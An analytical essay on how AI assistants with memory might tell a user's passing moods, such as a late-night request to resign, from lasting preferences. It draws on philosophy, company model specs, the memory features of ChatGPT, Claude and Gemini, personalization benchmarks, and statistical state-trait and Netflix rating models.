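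But almost everyone's preferences adapt to something. A runner who ruins a knee and comes to love swimming has adjusted sensibly, and telling them that they really want to run would be insulting. Elster distinguished adaptation that happens without a person noticing from a deliberate effort to want what is possible. An assistant can't reliably tell the two apart, but it can ask what the user would do if they had another job offer. If they would leave at once, the spring plan depends on a belief about the job market, which the assistant can help them check.

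Endorsement also doesn't last for ever. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling a research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful writing in the field then began to appear as preprints and laboratory papers, and for months the tool filtered it out without any error message. Illingworth recalls giving the instruction "in the kind of mood where restricting myself felt like rigour". So even a firm, explicit instruction, which would rank above a midnight outburst under every theory here, can come partly from a mood.

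When people change deeply, the tests may give conflicting results. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers choices such as becoming a parent, which can alter what a person values. Someone may endorse one life before the change and another after it, each time on calm reflection and with the best information they can get. The present person should arguably decide, since they have to live with the result, although instructions given in advance, such as medical directives, are a hard exception. But this rule would also leave the decision to the person asking to resign at 1:40 a.m.

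Asking the user what has changed would help in some cases. News about the department, for example, is a reason the user can state, and it will still apply the next morning. But not everyone should have to give a reason, because people who fall out of love with a partner or a profession often can't say why.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values in training, lists five things for Claude to consider when someone asks for help. The first is the person's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". The others are their deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy includes a user's right to "make decisions about things within their own life and purview", which must include decisions about their job. Wellbeing means giving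 "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user".

Two of their examples come close to the resignation case. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to fix it the user's way. By analogy, Claude would mention the spring plan and then write the letter, though code is easier to restore than a job. If a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and "consider whether to address it". Asking how the user is would fit this wording, and so would saying nothing and fixing the code.

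Askell and colleagues apply something like Harsanyi's test to reliance, which they consider acceptable when "a person would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but that changes if they have said they want to improve. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. But it shouldn't make assumptions about what the user "really" wants "beyond what is reasonable".

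OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it rewrote on 29 October 2026. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says GPT should consider how the user might respond if given relevant information or more time to think. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise such considerations "when appropriate", but it must not treat its prediction of what the user may eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

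This rule is close to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's view, because OpenAI lets the model predict a considered preference but not act as if the user had already expressed it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the related aim of human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section in October 2025 that discourages language likely to contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

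The new Spec also has rules on memory, which the German trade site KIberblick summarises in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A model should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

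This means GPT shouldn't turn "help me resign tomorrow" into a standing preference, or refuse to write the letter because it has inferred that the user prefers stability. It is less clear what GPT should do with "I'm done with this job", which isn't a request. The spring plan is also difficult. The user stated it outright in earlier conversations, so the Spec's rule about inferred preferences doesn't obviously apply. Askell and colleagues say that later instructions generally take precedence over earlier ones, "but not always", and their example is a game that a user sets up within a single conversation.

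The most important phrases in both documents, "appropriate weight" and "when appropriate", are also the vaguest. Neither specifies how much a tired user's long-term interests should count against a clear request. Askell and colleagues call the question of how much latitude to give people "frankly, a difficult one", though they mainly have users' unverified claims in mind. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, and so teach little about hard cases. The angry email example arguably has this fault, since few people would object to a quick "Are you sure?" before sending one. It would be harder to say what GPT should do if the user had meant every word for a year and had only now found the nerve to write it.

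Both companies also rely on the user's reflection, and the assistant may take part in it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. People may well hold firmer views about their own jobs than about a dataset, but if an assistant brings up the spring plan at 1:40 a.m. and the user agrees to wait, that agreement may partly reflect how the assistant put the question.

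## What assistants choose to record

An assistant can mention the spring plan at 1:40 a.m. only if it has already stored the plan, and that night's message can affect next month's advice only if the assistant stores it too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described what their assistants try to remember. Their announcements and help pages cover deadlines, diets and travel much more than moods.

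### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, was a list of "saved memories" that the model wrote during conversations. OpenAI says the feature relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. The company compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past conversations and writes memories from them without being asked. OpenAI kept saved memories alongside it because dreaming wasn't yet good enough to work alone. The June 2026 version needs about a fifth as much computing power to serve free users. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* points out that this lets OpenAI extend dreaming to free accounts for the first time.

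Dreaming could in principle handle passing moods better than saved memories did. A model that takes notes in the middle of a conversation must decide on the spot, while a background process can compare one night's message with months of daytime planning. Whether it does so depends on what OpenAI built it to do, and the company names three goals:

1. Carry forward useful context, so that a user can mention something once and ChatGPT will remember it.
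2. Follow preferences and constraints, such as a vegetarian diet.
3. Stay current, so that a note about a party "next Saturday" doesn't still call it upcoming on Sunday.

None of the three goals is to tell moods from preferences, so a system could do well on all of them while storing every passing mood as a lasting preference. The first goal may encourage this. One mention is enough to record a camera model, but it is weak evidence that someone wants to leave their job.

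The second goal has a similar difficulty. One of OpenAI's examples of a preference is "don't bring up Stan again". A user might mean that permanently, or might say it after an argument and reconcile with Stan within days. OpenAI doesn't say when such an instruction should lapse.

The third goal, updating dated facts, works well for the trip to Singapore because trips have an end date and usually go ahead. "Help me resign tomorrow" also has a date, but the right update is less obvious once that day has passed. "User resigned" would be false if the user went to work as normal, while "User wanted to resign" would be true but wouldn't show whether they still want to.

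Dash and colleagues cite an OpenAI policy that ChatGPT should not save short-lived or trivial facts unless the user asks. OpenAI's Model Spec also has a rule against turning one-off requests into lasting preferences. The three published goals don't test whether ChatGPT follows either rule.

### Claude and Gemini

Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's chats, updated every 24 hours, and a few organisations still have that version. The current version saves separate topics during the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and Claude takes this into account in the next conversation. If a user talks about resigning one evening, the same process could save a note about it that night. A daily summary might also have included a calmer conversation the next morning, although Anthropic doesn't say that it compared the two approaches.

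Anthropic excludes information from Claude's memory mainly by subject. Users can opt in to having Claude remember sensitive topics, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. None of these rules depends on how long a statement is likely to stay true. Claude would probably leave out "I'm too depressed to go in tomorrow" as health information but could save "I'm done with this job" as professional context, even if the user wrote both on the same night.

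Users can also turn memory off for a single chat, but only before they send the first message. Someone who starts by asking about a bus timetable and ends up writing about their job can't turn memory off partway through.

Gemini's simplest source of information about a user is a list of things the user has asked it to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". Gemini can also draw on earlier conversations without being asked. Only subscribers had this feature at first, but 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reported that Google was extending it to free users worldwide.

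Since January 2026, Google has also offered Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini search a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data with permission. Gemini doesn't have to choose what to record from this material, because the emails and photos already exist and it can search them as needed. It may infer that a user likes golf even if the user never says so.

Users can turn Personal Intelligence off for one chat, but Google warns that Gemini may still use that chat to personalise a later one. They need a temporary chat to prevent this. In Claude, turning memory off for a chat also stops Claude from saving anything from it to memory.

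*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that Google added in November, where users can check and correct what Gemini remembers. *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (Emirates 24|7, 2026) names categories that include relationships, professional background and projects, and travel and devices. Like Anthropic's rules, these categories sort information by subject, not by how long it will last.

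Google acknowledges that its assistant can misjudge what users want. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) uses "tunnel vision" for a model's tendency to rely too heavily on one interest, as when it plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. He also warns that Gemini may suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who had bought tickets for their brother's birthday, or recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the day after buying it.

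*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when they go only because they love their son. Waiting for more evidence wouldn't help, because hundreds of photos are already plenty and the mistake is about why the parent was there.

The case of the returned book is similar to a passing mood, though neither Woodward nor Venkatachary mentions moods. Someone buys a book they want, changes their mind within a day, and Gemini takes only the purchase into account. Correcting the model doesn't always work either. Venkatachary admits that a user who says "I don't usually eat steak" may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. A user who writes "I didn't mean it about the job" could have the same problem.

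### What donated accounts contained

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had recorded about 80 people who donated their histories, 65 of whom had at least one memory entry. They counted entries that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, so their results cover saved memories, not dreaming. In the conversations that produced any entries, about one message in eleven led to a new one. No detected request to remember preceded 96% of the 2,050 entries, so the "strong cues" that OpenAI describes must usually have been something other than requests.

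The researchers then used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the mental states mentioned in each entry. It detected psychological content in 52% of entries. Of those, 73% contained desires, 16% intentions, 14% emotions and 11% beliefs, with some entries given more than one label. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT mostly stores durable information about people rather than transient states, in line with OpenAI's policy.

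The percentages don't establish this, because the researchers class desires as durable without measuring whether they lasted. Their category covers preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, so a lifelong diet and a passing resolution both count. One of their examples records that a user had "expressed a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life", but people often forget such desires within weeks. To find out how many of the desires were endorsed preferences, the researchers would have had to ask participants some weeks later which entries they still agreed with.

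It is also unclear how much ChatGPT filtered what it saved. Entries with desires outnumbered entries with emotions by about five to one, but people mostly go to an assistant because they want something. If the participants expressed desires five times as often as emotions, saving their statements at random would produce the same ratio.

The entries ChatGPT recorded were fairly accurate. GPT-4o compared each one with the user's history and classified 77% as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

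One of the weakly supported entries came from a user who wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana." ChatGPT recorded, "User likes Nirvana." This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend, like the person who bought concert tickets for their brother. They might also have wanted that kind of music for just one evening. The entry leaves out the original request, so nobody reading it later can tell how weak the evidence was.

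An accurate note can still mislead. If ChatGPT had recorded "User wants to resign" after the 1:40 a.m. message, the note would presumably have received the top rating even if the wish was a passing one, because the scale measures whether an entry matches the conversation.

The study also shows that a written policy doesn't guarantee what ends up in memory. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as details of health or religion, unless the user asked. GPT-4o found such information in 7% of entries, but less than 7% of all entries followed any user request. The 7% figure is rough because GPT-4o's labels agreed with the researchers' own only 74% of the time on this task. The same policy covers short-lived facts, and ChatGPT may not follow that part reliably either.

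### Written rules for keeping moods out

Researchers who build memory tests have had to write more explicit rules. *MemBubble* started with about two million real conversations and discarded those that mainly involved tasks such as translation or proofreading, which it classed as temporary needs. A language model then extracted preferences and quoted the user's words as evidence, and another checked that each preference didn't go beyond what the user had said. Two more judges applied the benchmark's rule against transient emotions, and both had to accept the preference. Because every model read the same conversation, none could check whether the user wanted the same thing a month later.

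OpenAI's developer guide *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026) uses the example of a travel-booking assistant, which should save only information that is durable, useful for later decisions and explicitly stated by the user. New notes go into a temporary list. At the end of the session, a model moves the lasting ones into long-term memory and drops those that apply only to the moment, which phrases such as "right now", "tonight" or "tomorrow" can mark. A traveller who usually prefers the aisle can therefore ask for a window seat "this time" without changing their profile.

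Under these rules, the model should drop the part of the resignation message that contains one of the phrases, "Help me resign tomorrow", but it might keep "I'm done with this job", which contains none. The guide also calls for notes to be written as durable statements, without "User said...". This does little harm to a note like "Prefers aisle seats", but "Wants to leave their job" no longer shows that it came from a single remark.

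### The resignation message at DyadMem's gates

Tao and colleagues wrote stricter rules for labelling the conversations in their benchmark, DyadMem. Anything that goes into long-term memory, other than a record of an event, must pass four gates:

| Gate | Requirement | The resignation message |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | The user states or confirms it directly | Passes, because the user says it outright |
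| Correct subject | It is about the right person or thing for that type of note | Passes, because it concerns the user's own plans |
| Future value | Recalling it later would change an answer or decision | Passes, because it affects advice on training, money and moving house |
| Irreplaceability | The assistant couldn't easily find it elsewhere | Passes, because no public source contains it |

"User likes Nirvana" would fail at the first gate, since the user never said so. The resignation message passes all four.

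A separate list of exclusions keeps it out. By default, the rules leave out one-off emotions and complaints. Under these rules, venting shouldn't be taken literally, one complaint doesn't prove anything lasting, and "one plan is not a long-term goal". The spring plan would still get in, because the rules accept a temporary stage of life, such as preparing for an exam, if the user shows a sustained intention.

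However, an explicit statement can also count under the rules without repetition. Whoever applies them must therefore decide whether "I'm done with this job" is an explicit statement or a one-off complaint. The gates needed to settle that question, which can't be answered from the wording of the message.

DyadMem would still record the message, because it stores events separately and doesn't require them to pass the gates. The note might read, "On 3 June, the user said they were done with their job and asked for help resigning the next day." The rules forbid turning a plan into a completed action, so the note could not later become "User resigned" unless the user said they had. This is probably the best note any of these systems would produce, because it keeps the user's words as something they said on a particular date.

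The rules still have flaws. They require a date but not the hour, so a record may omit that the user spoke at 1:40 a.m. They also require the labeller to convert "tomorrow" into a calendar date. Someone still up at 1:40 a.m. on Wednesday may well mean Wednesday when they say "tomorrow", but a literal conversion gives Thursday.

DyadMem's synthetic users are also easier to understand than this one. Tao and colleagues told the model that wrote the conversations to give every change of mood a reason that readers could trace. When a preference changed, the user had to make clear what it replaced and why. The resignation message does neither, so it would have broken the benchmark's writing rules.

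### What strict admission would lose

Strict rules keep out lasting wishes as well as passing ones. In the earlier illustration, a rule that rejected every wish written at night would wrongly reject 54 of every 100.

The assistant may not record the wish even if the user repeats it. DyadMem's rules require each long-term note to be supported by a single message, with everything else in the conversation deleted. If the user writes something similar on four nights over two months, each message looks like a one-off complaint on its own, so the assistant rejects all four and leaves "staying until spring" in the profile.

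Strict rules about what to store also favour users who explain themselves. If the user had mentioned the reorganisation, the assistant could have stored it as a fact about the employer. A user who knows only that they can't face another year has given the assistant no such fact to store.

Recording notes too readily also causes problems, because a new note often replaces an old one. When Tao and colleagues tested how models updated their memories, about four in five of the deletions the models proposed were wrong. An assistant that recorded "wants to resign" as a preference might therefore delete the spring plan and then have no record of it to weigh against the outburst.

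Recording the message as a dated event avoids most of these problems. It lets the assistant notice a pattern without deciding on the first night what the user really wants. But current models are bad at recording events. The 20 models averaged about 16 out of 100 for events, about 25 for facts, and about 50 for rules on how the assistant should behave. The score combines how many of a model's entries were correct with how many of the correct entries it saved.

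Open-weight models saved only 15% of the entries they should have. If each of the four night-time messages independently had a 15% chance of being saved, the assistant would save at least two, the minimum needed to detect repetition, about 11% of the time. The real odds may be better, because a model is probably more likely to save a dramatic message about quitting than an average entry. But apart from the safety summaries that ChatGPT keeps for rare, high-risk cases, an assistant with such a memory could easily miss the pattern.

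## Telling a passing state from a lasting preference

Suppose the assistant saves all four night-time messages with their dates. It must still decide how much they should change its estimate of what the user wants. Treating each message as the latest preference would throw away months of planning, but ignoring them all would mean missing any real change of mind the user has at night. A simple statistical method can adjust the estimate partway.

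### How far to move

The method starts by splitting what a person says into three parts:

*y* = *θ* + *d* + *e*

Here *y*, the only quantity the assistant sees, is how strongly the user says they want to leave. *θ* is the lasting level of that wish, *d* is a momentary deviation caused by a mood or a bad shift, and *e* is noise, such as a clumsy phrase or a misreading by the assistant. Psychologists call lasting characteristics traits and passing ones states, so this is a state-trait model.

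Say it scores the wish to leave from 0 to 10. After months of daytime chats, it puts the lasting level at *m* = 3, with an uncertainty *P* of 1. *P* is a variance, or average squared error, so the estimate is typically wrong by about one point. Let *R* be the variance of the momentary deviations, with the noise included for simplicity. When a new statement arrives, the assistant moves its estimate a fraction *K* of the way towards it:

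new estimate = *m* + *K*(*y* − *m*)

At *K* = 0 it ignores the statement, and at *K* = 1 it believes the statement completely. The remaining error is (1 − *K*)(*m* − *θ*) + *Kd*, which combines what was wrong with the old estimate and what the mood added to the new statement. If the two are unrelated, the average squared error is

(1 − *K*)²*P* + *K*²*R*

A larger *K* removes more of the old error but lets in more of the mood. The total is smallest where its slope, −2(1 − *K*)*P* + 2*KR*, is zero, which gives

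*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Now the user says something at 1:40 a.m. that the assistant scores as 9. If night-time deviations have a variance of 9, *K* is 1/10 and the estimate rises from 3 to 3.6. If the user says the same thing on a calm afternoon, when the variance is 1, *K* is 1/2 and the estimate rises to 6. The assistant counts both statements but gives the afternoon one five times the weight.

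These numbers are invented, and they make people's wishes far more variable at night than the research suggests. The time-of-day studies measured people's average mood, not how much their wishes vary, and most of the differences they found were small. If night-time statements had only twice the variance of daytime ones, the estimate would rise to 5.

The result depends just as much on *P*. If the assistant has read that the user's department may close, it should trust its old estimate less. With *P* = 9, the night-time statement moves the estimate to 6, as far as the afternoon statement did. A good reason to think circumstances have changed can therefore cancel the whole discount for the late hour.

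The formula also assumes that deviations average out to zero, but exhaustion probably pushes people towards leaving more often than towards staying. If exhaustion adds two points on average, the assistant should treat the 9 as a 7, which lowers the estimate to 3.4.

Whoever sets *R* is deciding which circumstances distort what people say, the question the philosophers disagreed on. The formula doesn't require *R* to be smaller during the day. For the user who could admit only at 2 a.m. that they wanted to leave their partner, *R* should be large in the afternoon. The lasting level also isn't necessarily a preference the user endorses, since an unwilling addict's craving may be very stable.

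### Seven bad nights

Repetition should make the assistant more confident, but how much depends on what the repeated statements have in common. If the user says 9 on seven nights, and a separate mood affects each statement, the moods partly cancel out. The average of the seven has a variance of 9/7, so *K* rises to 7/16 and the estimate reaches about 5.6. Nine such statements would count as much as one made on a calm afternoon.

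If a single mood affects all seven statements, they all contain the same deviation, so averaging them doesn't cancel it and the variance stays at 9.

| What the assistant hears | Variance | *K* | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 9 at night | 9 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| One 9 by day | 1 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Seven 9s at night, separate moods | 9/7 | 0.44 | 5.6 |
| Seven 9s at night, one shared mood | 9 | 0.10 | 3.6 |

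Real cases will usually fall between the last two rows. If moods on any two nights have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average over *n* nights is *R*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate reaches about 4.0 after seven nights and can't exceed 4.1, however many nights are added.

An assistant that only counts mentions can mistake a passing state for a lasting preference. Seven messages in one week about wanting to resign may come from one episode of sadness, which often lasted several days in Verduyn and Lavrijsen's study. Seven messages spread over seven months are much better evidence of a lasting preference, though not conclusive, because people who ruminate can repeat a thought for months without coming to endorse it. The assistant needs the dates to tell these cases apart, and a note such as "has said seven times that they want to resign" omits them.

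A shared cause doesn't always make the statements less informative. If the user is miserable every night because of a manager who is staying, the misery belongs in *θ*, not *d*.

### Good evenings on Netflix

Film ratings pose a similar problem, because a rating reflects both a viewer's taste and how generous they felt that evening. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) studied more than 100 million dated ratings of 17,770 films by about half a million Netflix customers.

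His simplest model adds a user's general severity to a film's general popularity. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* does 0.5 better than average and Joe rates 0.3 lower than most people, then the model predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9. Koren then let Joe's severity vary with time:

*b*ᵤ(*t*) = *b*ᵤ + *α*ᵤ · devᵤ(*t*) + *b*ᵤ,ₜ

The first term is the user's stable level. The second is a gradual drift, where devᵤ(*t*) grows with the distance in days from the middle of the user's rating history. The third is a deviation that applies to a single day. Koren added it because a user's ratings on a single day tended to cluster around one value. Mood is one explanation. Koren also suggests that ratings given together may influence each other, or that a different member of the household may have been using the account.

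He tested the models on later ratings by the same users. The error below is in stars and counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

| What the model allows for | Error |
|---|---|
| No change over time | 0.9799 |
| Films becoming more or less popular | 0.9771 |
| The same, plus gradual drift in each user | 0.9731 |
| The same, plus a separate deviation for each user and day | 0.9605 |

Adding the single-day deviations reduced the error about three times as much as adding the drift did, even though nobody can know in advance what a user's deviation will be on a future day. In a handbook chapter on the same model, Koren and Bell explain that they set the term to zero for future days and estimate past deviations only to remove them.

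Suppose a user gives three stars to 40 films on ordinary days and five stars to another 20 on one cheerful evening. Their average is 3.7, and a model without a term for daily variation would predict fairly generous ratings next month. A model with that term can attribute most of the extra stars to that evening and keep its estimate of the user's usual rating closer to 3. Koren and Bell call this "a kind of data cleaning".

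Cleaning may not account for the whole improvement. Many of the test ratings fell on days when the user had rated nothing else, so only cleaning could have helped with those. But when the user had rated other films on the same day, the daily term could have improved the prediction directly.

### Why Koren kept the old ratings

A simpler approach is to give old data less weight, so that last year's moods stop mattering. Koren tried this with several rates of exponential decay. Predictions improved as the decay became gentler and were best with none, even though his users' tastes did change. People still liked much of what they had liked years earlier. Decay reduces the weight of a good mood and a settled taste equally if they are the same age, so it loses useful information along with the noise.

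His other reason applies less well to an assistant. Old ratings also helped him learn which films are related, and he could apply that to every user. An assistant's notes about one person don't have this second use, so the case for keeping old ones depends on what they reveal about that person.

Koren did use decay in a second model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar films. In this model, the influence of one rating on another shrinks with the time between them, at a rate learned separately for each user. But he still trained the model to fit old ratings as closely as recent ones, because a user who rates two films alike in the same week shows that the films are related, however long ago that was.

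His method depends on having several ratings from the same day. Customers in his data gave about 200 ratings each over an average of 40 days, or roughly five on each day they rated films. If Joe rates five films on Tuesday and gives each one more stars than his history and the films' popularity would predict, the reason is probably something about Tuesday. If he rates only one film that day, the model can't separate the effect of a good mood from how much he liked the film.

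The resignation message is like that single rating, but the assistant could look at what else the user wrote that night. If they were also fed up with their flat, their sister and the bus company, a bad mood would explain all four complaints. It would be a poorer explanation if they were cheerful about everything except work.

Koren also looked for regular patterns, such as a day of the week on which users were more generous, and found none that helped much. His data had dates but not hours, so he couldn't test for an effect of midnight. But the deviations that mattered most were specific to a user and a day, so a general rule about late messages would not capture them.

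### What people come back to

Later behaviour can also help show whether someone acted on impulse. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate impulsive use of a platform from use that gives people what they want in the long run. They look at when people return rather than how long they stay, because someone may scroll for an hour out of interest or because they can't stop. They assume that both kinds of session bring users back, but that the effect of an impulsive session wears off sooner.

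They write the rate of visits at time *t* as

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ [*α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁(*t* − *t*′)) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂(*t* − *t*′))]

where *μ* is a background rate and the sum runs over all earlier visits *t*′. Each visit triggers an average of *α*₁ further visits through impulse and *α*₂ through utility. The decay rates *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how soon those visits come, with *β*₁ the larger.

In most of their simulations, *β*₁ is 4 and *β*₂ is 1. If a session triggers equally many visits by each route, the impulsive effect is at first four times as strong as the effect of utility, but two time units later it is only about a hundredth as strong. So a user who comes back late is probably coming back for something they value. The method compares the content of past sessions with the timing of later visits to estimate two sets of tastes for each user, one based on impulse and one on utility.

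Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both sets of tastes if the two decay rates differ and some further conditions hold. In simulations where they made the rates equal, the estimated tastes were badly wrong. When the rates were far enough apart, recommending by estimated utility gave simulated users the most utility the set-up allowed. When impulse and utility conflicted even slightly, recommending by both sets of tastes together gave them little more than half as much.

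These results show only that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the researchers generated all the visits from their own model. The method also needs a lot of data. To study the effect of the decay rates, they simulated about a million sessions for a single user, which someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce. The researchers do suggest pooling data from users who behave alike.

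An assistant could apply the same idea to conversation topics. A user who talks about resigning two nights in a row has probably let it go if they never mention it again, but probably hasn't if they ask about notice periods three weeks later. The timing is less informative when the user's state lasts. Depression or burnout that goes on for half a year fades as slowly as many preferences do, which is close to the case of equal decay rates.

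An assistant with memory would also break one of the proof's conditions, that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before. If the assistant mentions the resignation message the following week, the user may start talking about leaving again because the assistant brought it up. The timing can also mislead when a user stops asking about resigning because they have already done it, or when someone with a long-term addiction keeps returning to something that does them no good. Agarwal and colleagues leave out such addiction.

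### A stability score

Users explain themselves to language assistants in words, which gives the assistants more information than ratings and visits would. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether assistants can use these explanations to tell lasting preferences from passing ones.

For *To Memories and Beyond*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected several years of photos and videos from seven people, who described what was happening in each and how they had felt. A language model turned the records into 2,508 conversations. The researchers also built ChronoProfiler, a program that lists a user's attributes and gives each one a stability score. When a new attribute contradicts an old one, the program keeps both and uses their scores to determine which matters more. A new wish to resign would therefore not delete the spring plan.

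The score combines three measures:

- support, 1 − e^(−*n*/3), which rises with the number of mentions *n*
- duration, 1 − e^(−*D*/150), which rises with the number of days *D* between the first mention and the last
- recency, e^(−*L*/60), which falls with the number of days *L* since the last mention

ChronoProfiler weights these differently for each user, giving more weight to measures that vary a lot among that user's attributes, and then rescales the results from 0 to 1. The following example uses equal weights and leaves out the rescaling:

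| | Support | Duration | Recency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring plan: 6 mentions over 120 days, the last 10 days ago | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Resigning: 1 mention tonight | 0.28 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Resigning: 7 mentions on consecutive nights | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Resigning: 4 mentions over 60 days | 0.74 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.69 |

The score handles a single outburst sensibly, and it gives four messages over two months more weight than seven in one week. But during the bad week, the score for the wish to resign still rises from 0.43 to 0.65. Under the state-trait model, if the same mood lay behind all seven messages, the estimate should stay where it was after the first night. None of the three measures considers the user's state, so seven messages written while tired score the same as seven written while rested. The participants had recorded their feelings, but the formula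 doesn't use those records.

Zhou and colleagues tested profiles with and without the score on three language models. With the score, the models were better at describing the participants' habits, changes and motives, by 2.7, 2.0 and 0.3 points out of 100, but worse at making suggestions for a particular occasion, such as a gift for a certain friend, by 2.3 or 2.4 points each. The researchers think the score emphasised recurring preferences over details that mattered for the occasion.

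The loss is small, and it was measured on only 71 questions about seven people. Still, one would expect it, because an assistant that relies more on what someone usually wants will notice less of what they want today.

Predicting choices was hard with or without the score. The models tried to reproduce participants' rankings of several options. Random guessing would score 50 on average, and models that read a participant's entire history scored 58 or 59. One of them scored 61 when it saw the photos and videos, with dates and places, but none of the conversations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the conversations contained conflicting signals that the model couldn't resolve, while the pictures showed broad habits. Repeated behavior may therefore predict some choices better than what people say.

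### Intents that should expire

The benchmark in *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates lasting preferences, such as a hobby, from short-term intents tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical appointment. To build it, the researchers used a language model to turn more than a million records of social media activity, covering 200 users over 30 days, into detailed histories on six platforms.

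A preference counts as lasting only if it earns enough points. Each explicit action, such as a like, adds one point, and each implicit one, such as lingering on a post, adds half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, which would take 100 instances of lingering. A short-term intent needs only 3 points because it has less time to accumulate evidence.

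By that standard, four messages about resigning would be enough to show a short-term intent but far too few to show a lasting preference. Jiang and colleagues chose the thresholds to suit their data, and 20 messages would be too many to require before believing that someone wants a new job. Even so, the thresholds contrast sharply with ChatGPT's stated goal of remembering what a user mentions once.

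The researchers traced 1,554 interests through the month. Users kept returning to 77% of them, 13% faded, 8% were emerging and about 1% were short bursts. The sample consisted of sustained interests and would have missed most brief ones, so the 1% doesn't measure how common passing wishes are. An interest that lasts all 30 days may also still end on day 40, as a low mood in November might.

Assistants often kept relying on a user's short-term intent after it had expired. In one test, models had to answer a question related to an expired intent. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated intent 25.7% of the time when its memory was a written summary of the user, and 51.4% of the time when it used a commercial memory product that retrieves individual facts. Users who had finished arranging a cruise or shipping a car kept getting answers about cruises and car shipping. Agents that could search the full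 history relied on the outdated intent in 37% to 40% of cases, so access to the evidence didn't ensure that they recognised the intent as out of date.

In another test, models ranked social media posts before and after an intent expired. Eight combinations of model and memory scored between 44.9 and 60.3 out of 100.

These intents should be easier to handle than moods, since a cruise has an end date. The benchmark addresses moods only when a language model proposes a deeper motive behind an interest. The model must then also consider whether a trend, habitual scrolling or a passing mood explains the behaviour better. But it judges this from hashtags, and each "user" is a composite of about ten real people, so there is no single person to ask how they were feeling.

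### The mood has to be found first

An assistant must detect a mood before it can discount it. To give the 1:40 a.m. message a *K* of 1/10, it must first determine that *R* is 9 and not 1. Koren and Bell likewise reduce the effect of a good day only after identifying it.

The assistant can't tell from the message alone whether the user's lasting preference has changed. It should expect a statement to fall around its estimate with a variance of *P* + *R*. On an ordinary day, this is 1 + 1 = 2, which makes a 9 extremely unlikely for someone whose level is about 3. So the assistant can infer that something unusual has happened, which may be a mood that raises *R* to 9 or a real change in what the user wants that raises *P* to 9. Either way the total variance is 10, so both explanations make the message equally likely. But the assistant should estimate the lasting level at 3.6 if the cause is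 a mood and at 8.4 if it is a real change.

An assistant that attributes every surprising statement to a mood would choose 3.6 each time. It would discount what people say precisely when they had changed their minds, and its old notes would look more reliable than they were. To avoid this, it needs evidence from outside the message, such as a calm remark a week later, what else the user wrote that night, or whether there was news from the employer. The hour of the message helps a little. The content of the wish may not help much, since a fact's subject is a poor guide to how long it stays true.

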